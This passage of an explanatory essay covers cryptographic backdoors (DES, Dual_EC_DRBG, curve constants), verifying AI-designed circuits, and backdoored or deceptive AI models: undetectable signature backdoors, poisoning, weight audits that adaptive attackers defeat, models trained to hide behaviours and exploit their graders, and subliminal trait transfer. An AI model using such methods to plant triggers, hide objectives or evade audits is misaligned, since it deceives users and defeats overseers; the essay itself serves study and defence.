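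A project can therefore let a contributor's good record speed up the review of routine patches but still require an independent check for actions that could do much more damage, such as publishing a release or turning off a test. Jia Tan's record helped get approval for turning off a test at OSS-Fuzz.

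## Designs from a stronger designer: NSA cryptography and AI-made circuits

Knowing who made an artifact is not enough to trust it if the producer understands it better than anyone who could check it and might gain from a hidden flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has often been in that position. It protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, and for decades it was ahead of public researchers in cryptography. It influenced two American standards, the cipher DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, that came without an explanation of their key design choices. Outsiders suspected a backdoor in both. Dual_EC_DRBG almost certainly had one, but DES turned out to be stronger than it looked.

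### The tables in DES

IBM developed DES (the Data Encryption Standard) around 1974 for a banking customer, to encrypt messages from cash machines. NSA gave technical advice, and the US government adopted the cipher in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. Each round combines half of those bits with part of a secret key and passes the result through eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. The S-boxes are the only part of DES that simple algebra cannot undo, so its security depends on them.

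The government published every entry in the tables but not the reasons behind them. In 1976 a group of outside cryptographers worked out several rules that the tables followed. The rules could have been meant either to block an attack or to allow one, and many people suspected a trapdoor.

The answer began to emerge in 1990, when Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published a new kind of attack. DES mixes in the key with the operation XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For any message bits a and b and key bit k,

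(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

Because the key cancels out, an attacker who has two messages encrypted knows how the inputs to the first S-boxes differ without knowing the key. Some output differences are more likely than others, so the attacker can predict how the difference will probably pass through the rounds. A pair that follows the prediction to the end reveals part of the key.

Differential cryptanalysis broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer, but the full cipher held up well. Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes at IBM, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team knew about the attack by 1974 and required that, for any given difference between two inputs to an S-box, at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference. Each S-box that the difference reaches therefore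 reduces the attacker's chance of a correct prediction by at least three-quarters, and other design rules make the difference spread to more S-boxes.

The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found survives two rounds with probability 35/8,192, or about 1 in 234. The attack needs this to happen six times in a row, which it does about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, attempts. That matches their estimate of how many messages an attacker would need. The victim's machine would have to encrypt all of them.

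After talks with NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the tables' design secret because explaining them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. An honest designer can therefore have a good reason not to explain a design. Coppersmith had an interest in defending his own work, but anyone can check the published tables against the rules he listed.

Coppersmith mentions a newer attack that the designers did not foresee, Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, which needs less encrypted text. One of IBM's rules helped against it, but a stricter version would have helped more, and as far as he could remember the team had not used the stricter one.

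NSA also tried to weaken DES by persuading IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. Removing one bit halves the work of trying every key, so a 48-bit key would have been 256 times easier to find than a 56-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that found a DES key in under three days. NSA had helped protect DES against clever attacks while pushing for a weakness that favoured whoever had the most computing power. But anyone could see how long the key was and estimate the work needed to find it.

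### How Dual_EC_DRBG could be predicted

Encryption software needs secret random numbers, and it usually gets them by stretching a small amount of true randomness into a long sequence. A generator that does this keeps a secret number, its state s, and updates the state after each output. Anyone who learns the state can predict every later output.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding P to itself s times gives sP. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from sP to s. If x(…) means a point's horizontal coordinate, then

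output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP).

Someone who sees only the output should be unable to find either s or the next state. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.

Multiplying the output point by d gives the point that contains the next state. The attacker can then compute all later outputs, including any the victim uses as secret keys.

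The same trick works with ordinary numbers if powers replace multiples and we keep only remainders after division by 23. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so P is the remainder of 5³, which is 10. If the state is 7, the output is 5⁷, which leaves 17, and the next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. An attacker who sees the 17 and knows d can compute 17³, which also leaves 14. The attacker can then predict the next output, 5¹⁴, which leaves 13. With such small numbers anyone could find d by trial and error, but on the real curve that is infeasible.

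Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this weakness publicly in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities. Shumow and Ferguson replaced Q with a point for which they knew the secret, and 32 bytes of output were always enough to identify the state.

A suitable d exists for any choice of P and Q on this curve, so the only question was whether anyone knew it. A designer could easily choose d first and compute the matching point, but would have no practical way to find d after picking both points independently. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing the US standards agency, NIST, of deliberately adding a backdoor.

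### Similar evidence, opposite designs

When the government adopted each standard, outsiders knew roughly the same things about it.

| | DES, 1977 | Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm published in full | Yes | Yes |
| Choice of constants explained | No | No |
| Warning signs | Rules in the S-boxes with no stated purpose, and a short key | Slow, slightly biased output, and a point Q of unknown origin |
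| Published shortcut for breaking it | None | None |

Insiders knew more about Dual_EC_DRBG. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs the history from documents released later. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. In this design, such a key unlocks the backdoor. Johnson added that Q could have been generated in a standard way, but that NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

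Ferguson reported the problem to another standards body in 2005. NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". NIST then added instructions for users to generate their own points but recommended against doing so, and software that used other points could not be officially certified. In a draft discussing generators of this type, Kelsey had written "here's the limit of my competence" and asked colleagues for help, including "the NSA guys", so NIST was relying on NSA to review NSA's own design.

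Even after August 2007, people who understood the mathematics disagreed about what it meant. Reactions under a physicist's blog post, *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), ranged from outrage at NSA to the view that a backdoor was unlikely. In *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier described both the bias and the possible backdoor, and advised against using the generator at all. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers, and kept the standard.

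Recipients could reject Dual_EC_DRBG without settling that argument. The draft standard had offered three other generators, and Dual_EC_DRBG was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so it had little or no benefit to justify even a small chance of a backdoor. The choice was harder with DES, because a bank's alternative in 1977 was often to send messages unencrypted. Even if NSA had been able to read everything, DES would still have kept out ordinary thieves.

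Dual_EC_DRBG nevertheless ended up in dozens of commercial products and was the default in a widely used library from RSA Security. In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified documents that appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness. RSA then warned developers not to use the generator, as *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) notes. In December 2013 Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default. NIST later withdrew the generator.

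Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency holds d. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator only for its own use and was happy for others to choose their own points. The certification rule and a March 2007 change to the standard make his account hard to accept. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that the 2006 version was difficult to exploit if users mixed in extra input. The 2007 version added a step that removed this obstacle.

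George also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in practice. Bernstein and colleagues had already done so, using points of their own. On a 16-processor cluster, they broke a connection made with one version of RSA's library in under three seconds. Connections made with Microsoft's software took up to about three hours to break.

### Constants that anyone can recompute

Cryptographers responded to unexplained constants by deriving their own from public rules. The hash function MD5 takes constants from the sine function, and SHA-1 takes some from square roots. Cryptographers call these "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", because a designer who uses the digits of a famous constant cannot choose them freely.

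But the designer can still pick the rule. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a serious paper written as mock advice to a saboteur, tested how much freedom this leaves. They began with a weaker safeguard that NIST had used for its elliptic curves, which was to publish a number called a seed for each curve and compute one of the curve's constants by hashing the seed. Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so nobody can choose a constant and then find a seed that produces it. But a designer can try billions of seeds and publish only the one whose constant suits them. The researchers looked for a constant beginning with BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in 4.3 billion tries, and found one in seven hours on 41 graphics cards.

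The researchers then tried the same thing without a free choice of seed. Their procedure started from cos(1), used the newest standard hash function at its highest security level, and counted upwards until it reached a curve that passed all the public security tests. Every step looked natural, but the result contained the string BADA55, which had about a 1 in 130,000 chance of appearing by accident.

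The researchers had chosen the string in advance and tried about a million natural-sounding procedures. They allowed 17 famous constants and their reciprocals, ten hash functions and about three ways of turning a constant into bits. Those choices give about 1,000 procedures, and a few more, such as seed length, bring the total to about a million. Each option was easy to defend. For example, SHA-1 followed an existing standard, SHA-256 was "trusted" and "widely deployed", and SHA-512 offered "maximum security".

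*Failures in NIST’s ECC standards* (2016) gives the general formula. If a fraction ε of curves has a weakness that only the designer knows about, and the designer can choose among N curves, the chance that at least one of them is weak is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

which is about Nε when Nε is small. If one curve in a million is weak, a designer who follows a rule fixed in advance has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with a weak curve. A designer who can try 2²⁰ rules, about a million, succeeds about 65% of the time.

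The BADA55 string is harmless, and the work does not show that anyone has sabotaged a curve this way. The method also fails if weak curves are much rarer than one in N. Still, an explanation for a design is weak evidence if the designer could have defended thousands of other designs equally well. This applies to any AI system's explanation of its own design, because an AI can easily generate many candidates and a plausible reason for each.

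A public rule also protects nobody unless people recompute the result. Brainpool, a German group, published standard curves derived from the number e. Bernstein and colleagues found that none of the curves below the largest size came from the procedure in Brainpool's standard. A slightly different procedure in a later document did produce them. The mismatch looks like a mistake, but Bernstein and colleagues could find no public mention of it in the ten years since Brainpool published the curves.

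Designers have less room for manipulation if someone else makes the free choices after the design is fixed. Shumow and Ferguson suggested generating a new random Q for each copy of Dual_EC_DRBG, so that no single secret would let someone predict the output of every copy.

Another remedy is an open competition. To replace DES, NIST invited designs from anyone, and teams from several countries explained their choices and attacked each other's ciphers. In 2000 NIST chose a design by two Belgian cryptographers. Rivals have a strong incentive to look for flaws, but they can test only for attacks they know. IBM understood differential cryptanalysis about 16 years before it was published, so a competition in 1975 would probably have missed a cipher's weakness to that attack.

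### A chip circuit that people can check

AI systems now design circuits and algorithms that surprise the engineers who use them. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, removing unneeded bits. Google planned to use the change in an upcoming chip if checks confirmed that the circuit still did the same job. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean calls one of the agent's circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips.

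A counterintuitive circuit is acceptable if a machine can prove that it matches one people already trust. Suppose the old circuit outputs 1 when a and b are both 1, or when a is 1 and b is 0. The new circuit ignores b and simply outputs a. A checking program joins the two into a larger circuit that outputs 1 whenever they disagree, and then searches for an input that makes this happen. Here there are four possible inputs and the circuits agree on all of them:

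| a | b | Old circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, too many to list. Engineers instead compare two circuits with solvers that use logic to rule out huge groups of inputs at once. A solver finds an input on which the circuits differ, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Multipliers are especially hard for solvers, so engineers often have to break the proof into smaller parts.

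A completed proof that the new circuit's logic is equivalent to the old one's rules out even a secret trigger in that logic, no matter who designed the circuit or how many candidates they tried. The proof doesn't cover power use, timing or manufacturing faults, and any mistake in the old logic will also be in the new one.

The old circuit serves as the specification, much as the original CompCert did when AI agents translated it. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells users to start with code that already works correctly but needs to perform better. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), on software for computing on encrypted data, programs go back into the pool for further changes only if they score highly and pass the correctness check. If that check only runs tests, though, it gives much weaker assurance than a proof of equivalence.

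### When the new design should behave differently

An equivalence check would reject any change that gives better answers, because the new version has to disagree with the old one to be better. AlphaEvolve also improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. To check an improvement like this, someone must compare the new model's results with DNA whose sequence is already known, and that comparison has the same statistical limits as tests of a compiler.

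Some new designs produce answers that recipients can check one at a time. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network for electricity-grid problems so that it finds workable solutions to more than 88% of them, up from 14%. A grid operator can put each proposed solution into the grid's equations and discard any that breaks a limit.

Engineers traditionally design the metal structures in radio chips by experience and repeated simulation. Electronics For You describes a system from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University that generates a layout directly from performance targets. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta compared one amplifier's layout to an arbitrary pattern or a QR code. Radio chips have to be measured, and the group had the circuits manufactured and tested them. The circuits matched or outperformed designs by experienced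 engineers. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a separate system from the University of Southern California that also produces QR-like layouts, in days instead of months.

These layouts follow no pattern that would let an engineer predict their behaviour by eye. Measurement can still be good evidence that a radio circuit works, because its job is defined by a few quantities, such as power, bandwidth and efficiency. These quantities usually change gradually with frequency, so measurements at many frequencies are also good evidence about the frequencies in between. The behaviour of digital logic and ordinary software does not vary gradually in this way, so tests on some inputs do not show what will happen on others.

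But the measurements cover only the conditions engineers thought to test. A chip that works well in the laboratory may perform worse when it is hot or old, or interfere with a neighbouring part. Engineers who understand a layout can often guess which problems to look for and how to fix them. With a layout nobody understands, they need to test more widely and may have to generate a new design if something goes wrong.

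### Designs that people can read

AlphaEvolve's best-known design for Google's data centres is short enough to read. Google has to assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory wastes that memory. For each job and machine, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule sends the job to the machine with the lowest value of

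c + m + m/c + c/m.

Suppose a job would use half of the processor capacity and half of the memory on machine A. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1, or 3. On machine B, the job would use half of the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5, or 5.8. The rule picks A, which has the lower sum, because B would be left with plenty of memory and little processor capacity to use it. An engineer can see from the formula that it favours balanced use and, among equally balanced machines, those with more room.

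Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then installed it throughout its data centres and measured the result. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It only ranks machines that other software has already found suitable, so a bad ranking would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it.

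Google preferred AlphaEvolve's ranking rule to a neural network, partly because the rule performed better and partly because people can read it, predict what it will do and fix it. Being able to read the rule matters most when conditions change. If Google adds machines with an unusual mix of memory and processors, its engineers can work out from the formula how the rule will treat them, but they would have to test a neural network again.

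A reader can see all of a design and still not know its purpose. Anyone could read the S-boxes in DES, but outsiders did not understand their design until they learned of differential cryptanalysis, the attack it was meant to resist. Dual_EC_DRBG can be written as two short equations, which helped Shumow and Ferguson see that anyone who knew a secret number d could predict its output. They could not tell from the equations whether anyone had kept d.

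## Model weights that may contain a backdoor

Nobody can read a large AI model the way anyone can read the two equations of Dual_EC_DRBG. A model with 70 billion parameters is a list of 70 billion numbers, hardly any of which means anything alone. The numbers can't be checked against a specification either, because nobody has written down exactly what a language model should answer to every possible question. Google could have a machine compare its new circuit with the old one, but that check doesn't work for a new model, which is supposed to give different answers from its predecessor. A signature on the files shows only that these are the weights the producer published.

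That leaves testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries. Even a trillion random tests have about a 5 in 100 million chance of including a 64-bit trigger. Tests can also miss everyday triggers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor, triggered by the date, in AI agents that use software tools. Benchmarks missed it because they average over ordinary use.

### A backdoor that no test can find

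*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's inputs and outputs can detect. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company also wants to secretly sell applicants advice on which unimportant digits to change in their applications so that the model approves them.

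The company could make the model approve any application whose last digits match a secret formula. But anyone who found the formula in the weights could then produce triggers too. A digital signature avoids this problem because making one takes a private key, while checking one takes only a public key. The attack has four steps:

1. The company generates both keys and keeps the private one.
2. It treats each application as a message, m, followed by some unimportant digits, z.
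3. It adds a part to the model that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m. If it is, this part overrides the model's answer. Otherwise the model answers as before.
4. To get an application approved, the company signs m and replaces z with the signature.

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the altered model and the original disagree, even if they have the weights. Seeing many doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. The proof covers every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

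An auditor who inspects the model's internals might still notice the signature checker, since the construction does not disguise it. Further training may not remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes its weights.

### A backdoor hidden in the weights

The same paper also describes a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Training sets only the final weights, w₁ to wₘ. For an input x, which is a list of numbers, the network computes

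w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

and answers yes if the total is positive. Each g is a list of random numbers, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. In simplified form, the attacker picks a secret list k and draws every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by some whole turns plus about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every term in the sum, so the answer flips.

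If x were a single number, the trick would be obvious. Suppose k is 1 and the values of g are 0.5, 1.5 and −2.5. Adding 1 to x changes the three products by those amounts, so all three cosines change sign. The giveaway is that every g ends in .5. With hundreds of numbers in each list, the pattern shows up only along the direction of k. Finding that direction is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of similar problems.

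Even if the bank made the company prove that it had run the agreed training method on the agreed data, the model could still have this backdoor unless the bank also controlled the random numbers used in training.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-number backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one random hidden layer |
| Hidden from | Anyone who can only run the model | Anyone, even with the weights and training data |
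| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (for the cosine network) |
| What one doctored input gives away | Nothing that helps make another | The key, by subtracting the original input |
| Survives further training | Yes, if built to | Unknown |

Large language models fall outside the narrow class because their developers train every layer, but later work has extended the results. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites one proof for pretrained image models and another for a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor.

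These proofs show that a recipient cannot rely on a general test to find a backdoor, but they do not show that any published model has one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing hands without first looking for germs. The defence adapts a method that Blum and colleagues developed for getting correct answers from faulty programs.

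Suppose the true relationship is 2x + 1, and a backdoored model gets nearly every input right but returns 100 when x is 0. To find the value at 0 without trusting the model there, the recipient asks about two random points, say 4 and 6. The model returns 9 and 13, and the line through those two points gives the correct value of 1 at x = 0. The recipient repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results, in case the attacker has corrupted a few of the model's other answers.

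When the model has many input variables, the recipient picks two points on a line through the input being checked. Each point, on its own, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed range, because an attacker could corrupt the model's answers everywhere near that input without noticeably lowering its average accuracy. An older defence, which Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, fails against this attack because it averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input.

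Extending a line also magnifies small errors. If the model in the example had been off by 0.1 each time, returning 8.9 and 13.1, the line would have given 0.5 instead of 1, an error of 0.5. With n input variables, the basic method guarantees an answer accurate to within 1 only if the model is usually accurate to within 1/(20n), which is 0.00005 for 1,000 variables. A refined version reduces the magnification if the noise in the real data is harmless.

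The method also works for polynomials, but it needs more points on each line and its errors grow faster. A different technique covers yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on only a few inputs or follow a shallow decision tree. The recipient uses the suspect model only to find out which combinations of inputs matter, then measures the importance of each combination from their own data. This produces a new model that an attacker has practically no way to influence.

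These guarantees assume nothing about the suspect model except good average accuracy, which the recipient can test. They also require the right answers to follow one of these simple patterns, and the proofs mostly assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. These assumptions may be reasonable for some forecasting or scoring tasks. Nobody has shown that answering questions in English or writing code follows such a pattern, so the method does not yet help someone who downloads a language model.

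### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who cannot edit a model's weights may still be able to slip examples into its training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that such an attacker can't achieve the secrecy of the signature backdoor. The attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers and labels the training examples accordingly. If the finished model responds correctly to new triggers, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, training can't put it into the model.

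Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker used one of two secret rules:

- **Simple rule:** the number in one secret position is at least 512.
- **Scrambled rule:** multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, and divide by 1,024. The remainder is at least 512.

After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models with the simple rule recognised new triggers and non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy. A defender's model, trained on the same number of labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%. With the scrambled rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but could not apply the scrambled rule to new ones.

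The pattern also held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90%, and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, but a recipient deciding whether to adopt a model usually has none. In another experiment, the defender got examples by using an existing tool to search the backdoored model for triggers. The backdoor activated only when the input contained all of a set of secret strings. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

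The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, when investigators have seen a backdoor fire and want to block its other triggers. It also covers only rules that enter through the labels of training data, as when a stranger poisons an honest company's data. It does not cover a dishonest company that chooses the random numbers or edits the weights directly before handing them over.

### Reading the weights

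Some auditors look for backdoors in the weights themselves. This is easier when a supplier has taken a model the recipient already trusts and trained it further for a particular purpose (fine-tuning), because the auditor can study just the changes.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the code send its web requests to an address ending in `.invalid` instead of `.test`. A script turned each change in the weights into a one-page list of the words that change affected most. For example, one line showed that the change made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". A language model then read the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

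The detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. If 1% of the models a team received had this backdoor and the team rejected every flagged model, about 0.15% of the remaining models would still have it. That is just below the 0.2% break-even point for a loss of 500.

But that calculation applies only to this backdoor, which Bulut had in mind when designing the page. The method found none of 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address, and none of 48 that used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Comparing each model's outputs with the original's on six example tasks worked better, finding 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48 LoRA backdoors. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knew about it.

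Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead of its effect. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's early response to each token (a word or piece of a word), and compares this with the changes from several clean fine-tunings of the same model. When the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested.

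Khilar then tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked. One attacker added a training penalty whenever the trigger stood out in this measurement. The method then failed every time, while the backdoor always worked and the model's ordinary accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the network, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

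Removing a backdoor can be much easier once someone knows the trigger. In Khilar's tests, the attacks still succeeded 99% of the time after a round of further training on clean data. Deleting from every prompt the word that the method had found cut the success rate to an average of 5%.

All of these models had at most about a billion parameters. Khilar cites another detector that separated backdoored from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did little better than chance at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, also concluded that weight analysis gets much worse on large, complex models.

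Comparing weights is harder still if the supplier trained the whole model, because there may be no trusted earlier version to compare against. In an experiment Bulut describes, two AI auditors examined 103 public models whose weights the researchers had not altered. One auditor flagged a single model and gave no verdict on the other 102. If an auditor rarely reaches a verdict, its failure to flag a model is weak evidence that the model is clean.

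### Searching for hidden behaviour

Auditors can also question a model and watch what it does. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

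Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours across 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

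An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded about 83% to 87% of the time when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but much less often when it had learned from example conversations.

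These figures probably overstate what an audit could do against a hostile producer. Many of the behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, so the agent didn't have to guess a secret key. Every model also had a behaviour to find, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

Audits for backdoors can falsely flag clean models. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code only when it inferred that it was working with other AI agents. When an AI auditor was asked whether a model had any hidden rule, it nearly always said yes, even for a clean model. Asking it to name the trigger was more useful. It named the right trigger in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model, and named that trigger in none of 10 runs on the clean one. But the auditor had been given outputs produced both with and without the trigger, so someone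 had already thought to test the condition that caused the insecure code.

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for problems other than backdoors. It compared their ability and cost with those of American models, and measured how easily outsiders could hijack them or persuade them to ignore their safety rules, and how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. These results are useful to someone choosing a model, because a model that outsiders can easily hijack is dangerous even if its producer is honest. But they are very weak evidence about whether a model has a backdoor, because such tests would hit its secret trigger only by luck.

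### Training data made by another model

A company can avoid running someone else's weights by training its own model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The company then adopts a dataset instead of weights. This seems safer because people can read the dataset and remove anything suspicious.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure:

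1. Give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard any answer that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, on the remaining numbers.

The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than a student trained on numbers from a model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful tendencies, and found the effect with code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

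A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. For an input of two numbers, x and y, it outputs ax + by. The teacher and student are copies of this model that start with both weights at 0. Changing b to 1 gives the teacher its trait, which is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). The student trains only on (1, 1), for which the teacher also outputs 1. Ordinary training raises the student's weights equally until they add up to 1, so each becomes 1/2. The student now outputs 1/2 for (0, 1), so it has picked up half of the trait without training on that input.

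If the student had started with a = 1 and b = 0, it would already have output 1 for (1, 1), so training would have changed nothing and the trait would not have passed on. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, whatever the data is about. In their experiments, traits did not pass between unrelated models.

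### How well the finding has held up

When van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested preferences for politicians instead of animals. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for students trained on ordinary numbers. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and for a few animals it was reversed.

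Looking at the data would not have revealed the bias. A simple statistical classifier trained to tell the biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was fragile. It disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a LoRA add-on. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt, compared with 9% without any training.

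Later experiments found the effect in more settings. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not essential. They also found that it can pass between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though usually much more weakly. For number lists, they counted how often a student showed the preference more strongly than every comparison student trained on unbiased numbers:

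| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four results are far beyond chance. However, they come from trying many training settings on small models, and some of the strongest transfer between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's language skills, so the percentages are not estimates for commercial distillation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

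Tests that use number lists may understate how easily traits pass between different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between them when the training questions cover a wide range of topics, as they usually do in commercial distillation.

Some companies also train the student on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which carries much more information than the text alone. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, even after removing mentions of bears from the text. Much of the effect came from the probabilities the teacher assigned to animal names that never appeared in the text.

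### What distillers can do

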